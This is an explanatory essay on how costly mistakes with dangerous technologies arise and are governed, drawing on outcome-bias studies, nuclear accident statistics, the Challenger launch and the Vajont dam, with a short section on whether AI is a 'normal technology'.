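# Costly mistakes in managing dangerous technology, and the case for democratic control at several levels

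## What is meant by the price of a mistake and by democratic control?

Nuclear power, synthetic chemicals, large dams and genetic engineering can all harm people who had no part in the decision to use them. People in politics and safety research have long argued over who should make such decisions. One position is that the more powerful a technology is, the more harm one wrong decision about it can do, and that companies and governments do not become more careful to match. Its supporters propose public control at several levels, from the workplace to the world, to narrow the gap between the damage a technology can do and the care taken with it.

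Parts of this position are old. In 1970 the historian Lewis Mumford complained that technological society had no internal mechanism "for warning of defects or correcting them". Morone and Woodhouse quote him in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of how the United States regulates hazardous technology. They took such warnings seriously and looked for the damage, but found less than they expected. Civilian technology had caused no catastrophe in the United States up to then, and regulators had behaved more sensibly than their reputation suggested. The position therefore needs testing, and a fair test needs terms that do not assume the answer.

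### Risk, mistakes and bad luck

Technological risk combines the chance that a technology causes harm with the size of that harm. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's website, defines risk by the same two elements. The price of a mistake is a narrower idea, meaning the total damage from one wrong decision, including irreversible damage.

Risk and the price of a mistake can move in opposite directions. Suppose one plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills ten thousand. The expected toll is the same at both, one death per century, but the price of a mistake that causes the accident is a thousand times higher at the second plant. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999), a working paper on how to evaluate risks, describes a similar trend at the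 time, in which the worldwide potential for damage grows while the probability of the worst case falls. The price of mistakes can therefore rise even as accident rates drop, and a frightening worst case does not prove that life has become more dangerous.

The psychologist James Reason's distinction between the "sharp end" and the "blunt end" of a complex system helps identify who made a mistake. In his model, as *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* summarises it, doctors, pilots and engineers work at the sharp end, where a failure does immediate harm. Senior managers, regulators and governments sit at the blunt end, where a wrong decision weakens the system's defences but may have no visible effect until somebody at the sharp end slips. Deciding who should control whom also requires separating management mistakes from policy mistakes at the blunt end. A management mistake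 is a wrong decision inside the organisation that builds or runs a technology. A policy mistake is a wrong decision by a government or regulator, and it can be too lax or too strict.

Morone and Woodhouse's history of chemicals includes mistakes in both management and policy. In one case of mismanagement, an Allied Chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, illegally discharged dangerous effluents into the James River for three years. In 1975 its workers were found to have brain and liver disorders caused by the chemical kepone, and the river was closed to commercial fishing for several years. Policy was too lax in 1974, when the federal Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval only after workers at a Texas factory fell ill.

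Morone and Woodhouse's example of a policy that is too strict is the Delaney clause of 1958, which banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in laboratory animals, however weak the effect or small the dose. Its supporters in Congress meant to err on the side of caution. But as measuring instruments improved, they could detect traces of something objectionable in virtually all food, and the rule became so impractical that regulators rarely applied it. Mistakes of this kind are harder to spot because the harm lies in what people go without.

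A decision counts as a mistake if it was wrong given what the decider knew, or could have found out, at the time, regardless of how it turned out. People find it very hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 for inexcusable to +3 for clearly correct. In one description, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students knew the odds were the same whether the man lived or died, but on average they rated the decision 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

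Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study replicated the finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, using different people to judge the good and the bad outcomes, and found that ratings differed by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

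By contrast, people excuse recklessness when it ends well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near-miss in which chance helped to avert failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them. Tinsley wrote in a later article that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow such near-misses.

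Baron and Hershey grant that people who cannot tell what a decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad outcome as some evidence of a bad decision. The public is usually in that position when judging a company or a ministry. But a list of disasters is a poor measure of how many mistakes were made, because some disasters follow from sound decisions and many mistakes never appear on the list.

### The four parts of the price

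The price of a mistake depends on how many people it affects, how severely it harms each of them, how long it goes unnoticed, and whether anyone can undo it. Klinke and Renn's eight criteria for judging a risk include close equivalents: geographic spread, damage potential, the delay before harm shows, and irreversibility. Another of their criteria is how long the damage lasts, which matters for harm that is reversible in principle but takes generations to clear. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, similarly defined "significant risk" by combining severity, intensity, probability and duration with the number of people affected. Article 3 of the final law has no such definition.

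The parts vary independently, as two chemicals in Morone and Woodhouse's history show. Kepone gravely harmed workers at one plant and closed one river, and the discharges went on for three years before they came to light. The insecticide DDT reached almost everybody, and in the late 1950s the average person's body contained 5 to 7 parts per million. Nobody had solid evidence that this made people seriously ill, though DDT was plainly killing birds and fish. Persuasive evidence of its harmful effects took about twenty-five years to accumulate.

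Delay makes the other parts worse. If a faulty product goes to a million new households every year, a flaw found after twenty-five years has reached twenty-five times as many homes as one found after the first. In the meantime, people build their livelihoods around the product, which makes it harder to change. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change before its harms are known but hard to change afterwards.

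### Trial and error, and what defeats it

People normally limit the harm from their mistakes by trial and error. They act, observe the result and correct the action. Governments do this by setting a policy, then repeatedly watching its effects and adjusting it. Most social scientists who study decisions regard some trial and error as unavoidable, since no amount of planning removes the uncertainty at the start of anything complex.

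Trial and error can work well. American farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Orchardists were sceptical, but they needed the bees for pollination. Early entomologists settled the question by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, which killed a high percentage of the bees. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly did so. The error was bearable, the evidence of it was fairly prompt and clear, and the people who could fix it had a reason to care. Morone and Woodhouse name the first two as the conditions for trial and error.

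They also describe four features of modern hazards that take those conditions away.

- **Very large trials.** Factories released ozone-depleting fluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, for many years before anyone suspected harm. The trial took in the whole atmosphere, so nobody could contain an error or test for it realistically on a small scale.
- **Irreversible harm.** An underground reservoir of drinking water, once contaminated, can take centuries to recover. Correcting the policy does not correct the water.
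- **Slow feedback.** DDT needed its quarter of a century. Lead and asbestos needed longer.
- **Too many hazards to watch.** American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals in the 1980s, and toxicologists had adequately tested only about two thousand of them for their power to cause cancer.

The first three features are the same as reach, irreversibility and time unnoticed, which are parts of the price of a mistake. So when that price rises, each error does more harm, and the ordinary way of finding and fixing errors works less well.

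However, "defeat" may be too strong a word. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that trial and error had failed for pesticides, but found that it had partly succeeded. Long delays had slowed learning without stopping it, and consumers in the 1980s faced less danger from residues than their parents had. They add that the harm along the way was substantial and perhaps partly permanent, and that pesticides are an easy case because only about six hundred chemicals go into them, of which fewer than a third predominate.

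They would rather rebuild the conditions under which error is survivable than have regulators replace trial and error with analysis, which requires information that regulators lack. Their best example is American policy on gene-splicing research in the 1970s. The National Institutes of Health prohibited the riskiest experiments and required physical containment for the others, while researchers tested worst cases in the laboratory. The agency loosened the rules as reassuring results came in. But this approach depends on being able to contain the hazard and test worst cases deliberately, which is possible with bacteria in a laboratory but not with the ozone layer.

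### Layers and levels

A layer is one check that a dangerous decision must pass, such as an inspection, a licence or a vote. A level is the scale at which a body decides: workplace, company, town, state, nation or world. People often confuse the two terms, and the history of apples is a good way to distinguish them.

Early in the twentieth century, American growers sprayed their orchards with arsenic compounds, some of which stayed on the fruit. A careful grower could wash the apples or leave more time between spraying and harvest. In 1919, Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the residue that world commerce accepted. In 1925, federal inspectors found very high residues on New Jersey apples, and when the growers refused to clean them, the government seized and destroyed the fruit. Soon after, a British family fell ill from imported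 American apples. Britain threatened to embargo American produce, and the apple shippers' association took steps to limit arsenic on exports.

An apple could thus be checked on the farm, in a city, by the federal government and in Britain. That makes four layers but only three levels, since the last two are both national. If Boston had inspected the same crate twice, it would have added a layer but no level. A level of government can also be involved without adding a layer. The federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers about residues, with little success, but this added no layer because no apple had to pass a check. Similarly, an international limit on arsenic adds a layer only when somebody inspects apples against it.

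Several levels of control therefore make a technology safer only if they add real checks and no single flaw can defeat all of those checks. Levels can also work against each other. Residues on fruit for American consumers stayed above the British limit, which Morone and Woodhouse attribute to the farm lobby's strength in Congress.

### Three modes of democratic control

Democratic control is the public's power to shape, contest or reverse a decision. The main alternative is guardianship, rule by a small group thought better qualified than the public. Van Buuren (2025) groups the ways citizens can hold this power into three modes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a study of whether democracy and nuclear weapons are compatible.

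In the representative mode, citizens elect the people who make decisions. Citizens must be able to choose between distinct candidates, know enough to judge them, and remove them from office.

In the pluralist mode, organisations such as labour unions, parties and campaign groups try to influence decisions between elections through consultation, lobbying or protest. This requires freedom of association and groups that the state does not run. Van Buuren warns that such influence depends on money, rhetoric and reputation, so it is democratic only while a group's power is in some proportion to the number of people who support it. For example, a farm lobby kept arsenic limits loose, while people who ate apples had no lobby of comparable strength.

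In the participatory mode, citizens take part in decisions directly, through referendums, citizens' assemblies or participatory budgeting, in which residents allocate public money. This is easiest in communities smaller than a modern state.

All three modes depend on political freedom, political equality and access to information. A country does not need all three modes to work on every question, but at least one must give citizens real power over the decision. As van Buuren puts it, people must be able to "vote, organize, or participate their way into mattering". A consultation that officials can ignore does not meet that standard.

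Her definition is procedural. It concerns who can control a decision, so a public can have full control and still choose badly. This is the right kind of definition for testing whether democratic control reduces mistakes. If "democratic" meant "careful" or "safe", more democracy would reduce mistakes by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

Elections are largely a form of trial and error, in which voters see what a government has done and then keep it or vote it out. Anything that weakens trial and error also weakens elections, so public control after the fact is least reliable where mistakes do the most damage.

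Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. A missile can arrive minutes after a warning, and one person generally has the power to order a launch. A strike on another nuclear power would probably destroy the courts, parliaments and elections that might have held that person to account. Secrecy weakens democratic control even without a war, since American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public. Van Buuren concludes that such weapons can never be under full democratic control, but that they could be under more of it, chiefly before any launch. A state willing to delay its retaliation could include more people in the decision, and one willing to keep fewer secrets could let voters judge its plans.

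## Do mistakes become more costly as technology advances?

A nuclear launch is about as costly as a mistake can get, but few technologies resemble nuclear weapons. To ask about technology in general, it helps to split the expected yearly loss from mistakes into three parts:

N × p × D

N is the number of decisions each year that could go seriously wrong, p is the chance that any one of them does, and D is the average damage when one does. Suppose a country makes 1,000 such decisions a year, one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $1 billion. On average, the country would have one failure every ten years and lose $100 million a year.

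If D doubles every ten years, N × p must halve every ten years for the loss to stay level. After fifty years each failure would do 32 times the damage, so failures would have to drop from one every ten years to one every 320 years. N also tends to grow as a technology spreads, and when it does, p must fall even faster. The doubling is an assumption, and the calculation shows only how much more careful people would have to become if it held.

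Averages make little sense for a mistake that nobody can recover from, because later good years can't make up for it. The useful number is the chance of never making such a mistake. If p now stands for the chance of making one in any given year, the chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T. Over a century, that is about 37% when p is 1%, and 90% when p is 0.1%. If p stays constant, however small it is, the chance of avoiding the mistake falls towards zero over time. But if p starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of never making the mistake is about 82%. Over the long run, whether p keeps falling matters more than how low it is today.

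A period without a disaster is weak evidence about its yearly probability. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each year since then, the probability of going 81 years without one would still have been 44%.

### Reasons to expect larger damage

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024) that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to improve it and to damage it, which is one reason D might grow. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are far easier to develop now than they were then. He expects somebody eventually to discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to do catastrophic damage, though no such recipe exists today. The idea is close to the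 philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen admits that his expectation rests partly on intuition, and that physicists and chemists tend to share it more than economists do.

He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that people had been able to absorb the growing effects of technology by spreading their activities over a larger area. Nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate affect the whole earth, so there is no larger area to spread into. This is a better argument than the one from intuition, because it rests on a limit that earlier technologies had not reached. Both arguments concern what could happen, but nuclear power also provides an unusually well-studied record of what has happened.

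### The record of nuclear accidents

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) searched published sources for accidents anywhere in the civil nuclear industry, from uranium mines to power stations. They counted any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and found 174 between 1946 and 2014. For each one they added up the cost of destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million per death. Because small accidents often go unreported, most of the analysis uses only those that cost $20 million or more.

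The number of accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and has been roughly stable since. The median accident cost $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, perhaps because of reforms that followed the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the worst accidents can still be very costly, and Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the data.

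The costs after 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is (u/x)^α, where u is the smallest cost counted. The lower α is, the larger the share of the total cost that comes from the largest accidents. Wheatley and his co-authors estimate α at about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. When α is below 1, the distribution's average is infinite. Real damage must have a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is, and the expected loss, and therefore D, depends heavily on the guess. If Fukushima was the worst accident possible, the world should expect to lose about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident is ten times as costly, the figure is $4 billion to $5 billion, and if it is a hundred times as costly, $11 billion to $20 billion.

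The largest accidents may be even worse than this distribution predicts. Four of them (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) released far more radiation than expected from the pattern of smaller accidents. The study calls such outliers "dragon-kings" and attributes them to accidents that, beyond a certain point, set off further failures and run out of control. But a large release does not necessarily cause great harm. Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within fifty miles of Three Mile Island received, on average, a dose from the accident of less than 1% of their normal yearly background dose.

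*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) used a larger set of 216 events and concluded that accidents were "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". The final version of the first paper, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, compared with every 50 years in the 2015 version.

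The claim about severity rests on very few accidents, since Chernobyl and Fukushima make up 84% of all the costs. The cost estimates are also uncertain. Chernobyl was put at $32 billion in the 2015 version, but at $259 billion in the list in Hakner's (2016) University of Sussex news article, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. Most of the world's reactors are of older designs, so the pattern does not show that accidents at more advanced reactors cost more.

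The American nuclear industry's trade body, NEI (2011), had already objected to Sovacool's earlier use of a broad definition of "accident". NEI has an obvious interest in the matter, and its objection matters little here because the $20 million threshold excludes trivial cases.

Two of the same researchers made a more serious correction. The industry normally estimates risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and giving each a probability. For new plants, international guidelines require a meltdown risk of no more than one in 100,000 per reactor per year. If that had been the true rate all along, there would have been an 86% chance of no meltdowns in the 15,000 reactor-years accumulated worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). There were five, counting Fukushima's three reactors separately. Rose and Sweeting (2016) similarly estimated one meltdown per 3,704 reactor-years,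 and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents.

A historical average hides any recent improvement, however, and meltdowns are too rare to reveal a trend. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, therefore studied near-misses. They added up the estimated chances that each near-miss would have become a meltdown, then divided the total by the years of operation. By this measure, the risk in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to one in 10,000 per reactor per year or lower. They multiplied this risk by $100 billion, their rough average for the damage from a meltdown, and got $10 million per reactor per year. That is about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the corresponding cost of fossil fuels.

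That may be too optimistic. One of the authors worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, and the American regulator's risk models had failed to capture 30% of the significant near-misses between 2000 and 2010. But the improvement is too large for bias alone to explain. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) found the heavy tail again in better data, a much larger collection of near-misses, and attributed 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant. They calculated that new designs that dealt with those causes could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to one every 300 years worldwide.

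### Damage per mistake and total harm

Nuclear power looks much less frightening when measured in deaths. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, law professor Edward Parson compares its three best-known accidents with coal. The table combines his death tolls with the costs in Hakner's list.

| | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None projected | $11 billion |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, and about 4,000 projected from cancer | $259 billion |
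| Fukushima, 2011 | About 50 from the evacuation, and almost none projected from radiation | $166 billion |
| American coal-fired power, 2010 | 13,200 from respiratory illness | No single accident |

The Fukushima figure is probably too low. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) attribute at least 573 deaths to the evacuation and expect hundreds more from cancer. Even so, deaths account for little of the cost. At $6 million each, 573 deaths come to about $3.4 billion, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest comes from abandoned land, lost power and clean-up.

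Parson imagines replacing every American coal plant with Chernobyl-type reactors run by Soviet operators. He writes that the country could then have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. By his own figures, this slightly exaggerates the savings, because three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, only about 1,100 fewer than coal. With two a year, the switch would easily save thousands. The comparison also depends on the year chosen, since tighter controls had already cut coal's annual toll from 23,600 in 2004 to about 13,200.

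Coal does this harm when everything works as intended. N × p × D does not include its victims, because they die without anyone making a mistake. A technology whose mistakes can do great damage may therefore still do less harm in total than the one it replaces. Comparing only their worst accidents would then lead to the wrong choice.

In civil aviation, a single mistake can now do more harm than it once could, but total harm has fallen. A modern airliner carries far more people than an early one, so a crash can kill more. Yet fatal accidents have declined for decades, as Parson notes, and airlines carefully track the small failures that kill nobody. It helps that the harm from a crash is roughly limited to the people on board and beneath the flight path, whereas nuclear power has no such obvious limit.

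Mistakes can also do great harm without advanced technology. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. Four years later, Morone and Woodhouse called it the worst civilian technological disaster in history. The harm depended more on how poisonous the chemical was and how many people it reached than on how sophisticated the factory was.

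### Can societies learn their way to safety?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that too much fear of the worst case could make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people become safer mainly by trial and error. If they must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they can never act, and existing dangers continue to kill them. New technology also makes societies richer, and richer societies can afford hospitals, sturdier buildings and help after a disaster. Suppressing one risk may also expose people to another. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, for example, and any coal burned in their place also harms people.

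The standard reply is that trial and error lowers p, the probability of a mistake, only if someone survives earlier mistakes to learn from them.

Wildavsky has the stronger argument for most technology. The world as a whole could recover even from Chernobyl, and the reforms that followed made accidents rarer. Earlier accidents also led to improvements. After a loss of control at an American experimental reactor in the 1950s, a new rule required reactors to be designed so that rising power tends to slow the reaction. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants. But the improvement did not extend to the largest accidents, which came to dominate the total cost after Three Mile Island and continued to do so after the Chernobyl reforms.

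Near-misses partly solve this problem, since people can learn from a disaster that almost happened. The hundredfold fall in American meltdown risk suggests that the nuclear industry did learn, though an actual meltdown prompted much of that work. Near-misses can also mislead people. Dillon and Tinsley found that those who knew of one went on to choose the riskier option. Some mistakes may also have no smaller version to learn from. The reply to Wildavsky is decisive for those mistakes, but they are hard to identify in advance.

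### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about AI that resembles Wildavsky's. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades to unfold. They think that most of the risk comes from using AI and little from developing it, and that organisations are slow to use it where errors have serious consequences.

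One example is a tool for predicting sepsis made by the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. The error was bad, but people could find and correct it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety required each round of testing on real roads to be only somewhat larger than the last. In the formula, N stays small while p is high.

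The argument is about how quickly people put AI models to use, so the models' large gains in capability since 2025 do not refute it. Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the argument because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. They argue that restricting who can have powerful models would be brittle because rivals can match the best ones within months.

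They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the original essay but thinks AI poses dangers that even its developers cannot foresee, and that these dangers may justify keeping some models off the market. Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

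The nuclear record supports that objection. The median accident became cheaper after 1980, while the total cost came to depend on two disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to other outcomes. Even if they are right about the median, they leave open how likely the worst cases are, and those cases may account for most of the expected loss.

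## How do organisations running dangerous technology make serious mistakes?

The more damage a technology could do, the more the people running it have to reduce the chance of serious mistakes. Accident researchers have found several reasons why organisations fail to do this, even when nobody in them is reckless. Everyday pressure can make working practices less safe over time, people can get used to warning signs, and faults can build up without decision-makers seeing them.

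### Drift towards the edge of safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and an accident can happen beyond the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both move the work towards the third edge. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules, and they tend to keep those that save money or effort.

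Organisations can make serious mistakes even when no one chooses to be unsafe. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries carried excess loads, and the ship sometimes took too many passengers. Managers had moved it to a port where it had to dock differently, and they kept the crew under time pressure. Each group was saving time or money in its own area, and none could see the combined effect.

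Even well-protected systems can gradually become unsafe. Engineers usually give a dangerous plant several defences, so staff can bypass one to save effort and see no harm. Whether their shortcut is safe depends on other people's shortcuts, which they don't know about. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Eventually an ordinary slip sets off an accident, and preventing that slip would probably only have postponed the accident.

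Rasmussen's evidence came largely from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Such reports cannot show how common drift is, because they omit firms that faced the same pressure but had no accident. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, but it rests on his assumptions, so it mainly shows that his account is coherent. The fall in the risk of meltdown at American reactors after Three Mile Island suggests that drift is reversible.

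Cost pressure and the wish for less work lead organisations to drift away from safe practice, and both are much the same whether the worst accident would kill ten people or ten thousand. More dangerous plants usually have more defences, which make them safer at first but also make it harder for people to notice when they are becoming less safe.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns were enough, since they work only as long as somebody keeps them up. Wider safety margins also tend to disappear, because people adapt to them. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise close to it. That is good advice for driving a car, but it is much harder to follow when nobody knows where the limit is and crossing it once would be a disaster.

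### Survived anomalies and the Challenger launch

Organisations sometimes come to accept risks they would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers report and review the anomaly, find reasons to think it tolerable, and formally accept the risk. When the next flight goes well, people come to expect the anomaly, and only a worse one will attract attention.

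Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected hot gas not to damage them. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers worked out how much erosion a ring could survive, found that the damage was within that margin, and the flights continued. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot that had got past the first ring in a joint. That April, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

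On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected freezing weather for the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the boosters' rubber seals would work too slowly in the cold. In a conference call that evening they advised NASA not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the seals on the January 1985 flight. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. Four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

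The engineers' case had looked weak because the discussion centred on flights with seal damage, and one of those flights had launched at 75 °F. When the presidential commission on the accident added the flights without damage, it found that seals had suffered damage on all four launches below 65 °F, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, so the launch was a mistake even judged by what people could have known that night.

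Vaughan found that the managers who approved the 1986 launch of the shuttle Challenger had broken no rules. NASA had become used to damage to the booster rockets' seals, and in practice the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, blamed the managers much more directly. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. A different group of managers had become used to foam breaking off the fuel tank before a piece of it fatally damaged the wing.

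A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety, as are the decades without nuclear war. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Even with a 1% risk per flight, there was a 79% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without losing a shuttle. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should therefore have lowered their confidence in the engineers' figure only from 50% to 44% after those flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

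This problem gets worse as the possible damage grows, because a worse accident has to be rarer, and people learn very little about rare events from experience. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, its manager has a 99.6% chance of completing a forty-year career without one. If the manager lets the risk rise tenfold, the chance is still 96%. Most careless managers of such a plant will therefore train their successors and retire without a disaster, as most careful ones will.

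### Hidden faults and unheard warnings

Some organisations never notice the warning signs, and in others the people who notice them are not the people who make the decisions. The sociologist Barry Turner studied British accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that disasters usually had a long "incubation period", in which facts that contradicted people's beliefs about safety accumulated without changing those beliefs. The information was spread among different people, some of whom were busy with another, more obvious danger, and officials often dismissed complaints from outsiders because they were not experts. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, local council officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

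James Reason compared hidden faults, such as a bad design or a missing alarm, to germs that a body carries without falling ill. He focused on the faults themselves, while Turner focused on why the people who could correct them do not learn of them in time. Both accounts help explain one of the worst dam disasters in European history.

### The Vajont dam

On the evening of 9 October 1963, about 270 million cubic metres of rock slid off Monte Toc, in the Italian Alps, into the lake behind the new Vajont dam. The slide sent a huge wave over the dam and onto the town of Longarone below. The dam, then the tallest of its type in the world, stayed standing. According to The New World's *When the levee broke*, the official death toll was 1,917, including at least 457 children, and the true figure may be as high as 2,500.

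SADE, the private electricity monopoly of north-eastern Italy, had been planning the Vajont dam since the 1920s. Its geologist, Giorgio Dal Piaz, repeatedly approved the site, but he was hardly independent. *Vajont* (Armiero, 2026) recounts that in 1957 Dal Piaz, struggling to write a statement on an enlarged version of the dam, asked its designer, Carlo Semenza, to send him the wording.

In March 1959, with the dam well advanced, a landslide fell into the nearby Pontesei reservoir and killed a worker. SADE had the slopes above Vajont examined. Semenza's son Edoardo, a geologist, found that part of Monte Toc was an enormous ancient landslide that might move again. His father asked him to show the report to Dal Piaz and soften its conclusions. Edoardo later said the changes were superficial. Dal Piaz still expected only small, slow movements.

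SADE began to fill the lake in February 1960. In October a crack 2.5 kilometres long opened along the boundary of the ancient landslide, and in November 700,000 cubic metres of rock fell into the water. Leopold Müller, an Austrian expert whom SADE had consulted, estimated in February 1961 that about 200 million cubic metres were moving, and said that nobody could completely stop the movement. Carlo Semenza wrote to a friend that April that "things are probably bigger than us".

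So SADE had a good estimate of the landslide's size more than two years before the disaster. The experts disagreed about how it would move. *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013) reports that Müller thought it would come down in separate parts at different times. Francesco Penta, a geologist on the government's inspection commission, saw no immediate danger. SADE dug a tunnel to let water through if a landslide split the lake in two. It also commissioned tests on a scale model, using gravel to represent two successive slides of 20 to 40 million cubic metres each, far less than Müller's figure. Augusto Ghetti, who directed the tests, concluded that the lake would be "absolutely safe" at 700 metres above sea level.

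*History of the 1963 Vaiont slide* (Semenza and Ghirotti, 2000) describes the lake's three fillings. Edoardo Semenza, who co-wrote it, was also a witness with a family interest in the story.

| Filling | Highest level | Speed of the slope | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 1960 | About 650 m | More than 30 mm a day | Engineers lowered the lake to 600 m and the slope stopped |
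| October 1961 to December 1962 | 700 m | More than 15 mm a day | Engineers lowered the lake to 650 m and the slope stopped |
| April to September 1963 | 710 m | About 20 mm a day | Engineers began to lower the lake, but the slope accelerated and collapsed |

The second filling gave the engineers false confidence. The slope again reached a speed of 15 millimetres a day, but the lake was 100 metres higher this time when it did. Müller suggested that rock moved mainly when water soaked it for the first time. If he was right, the engineers could safely raise the lake a little at a time. The third filling at first seemed to confirm this, since the slope started moving again only when the lake rose above 700 metres. By then the engineers had come to accept the slope's movement as a normal part of filling the lake, as shuttle managers later did with damaged seals.

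Müller's theory was wrong. The engineers also did not start lowering the lake until late September, weeks after the slope had sped up. Semenza and Ghirotti cannot explain the delay, but they suggest that SADE's transfer that spring to ENEL, the new state electricity agency, had slowed decisions.

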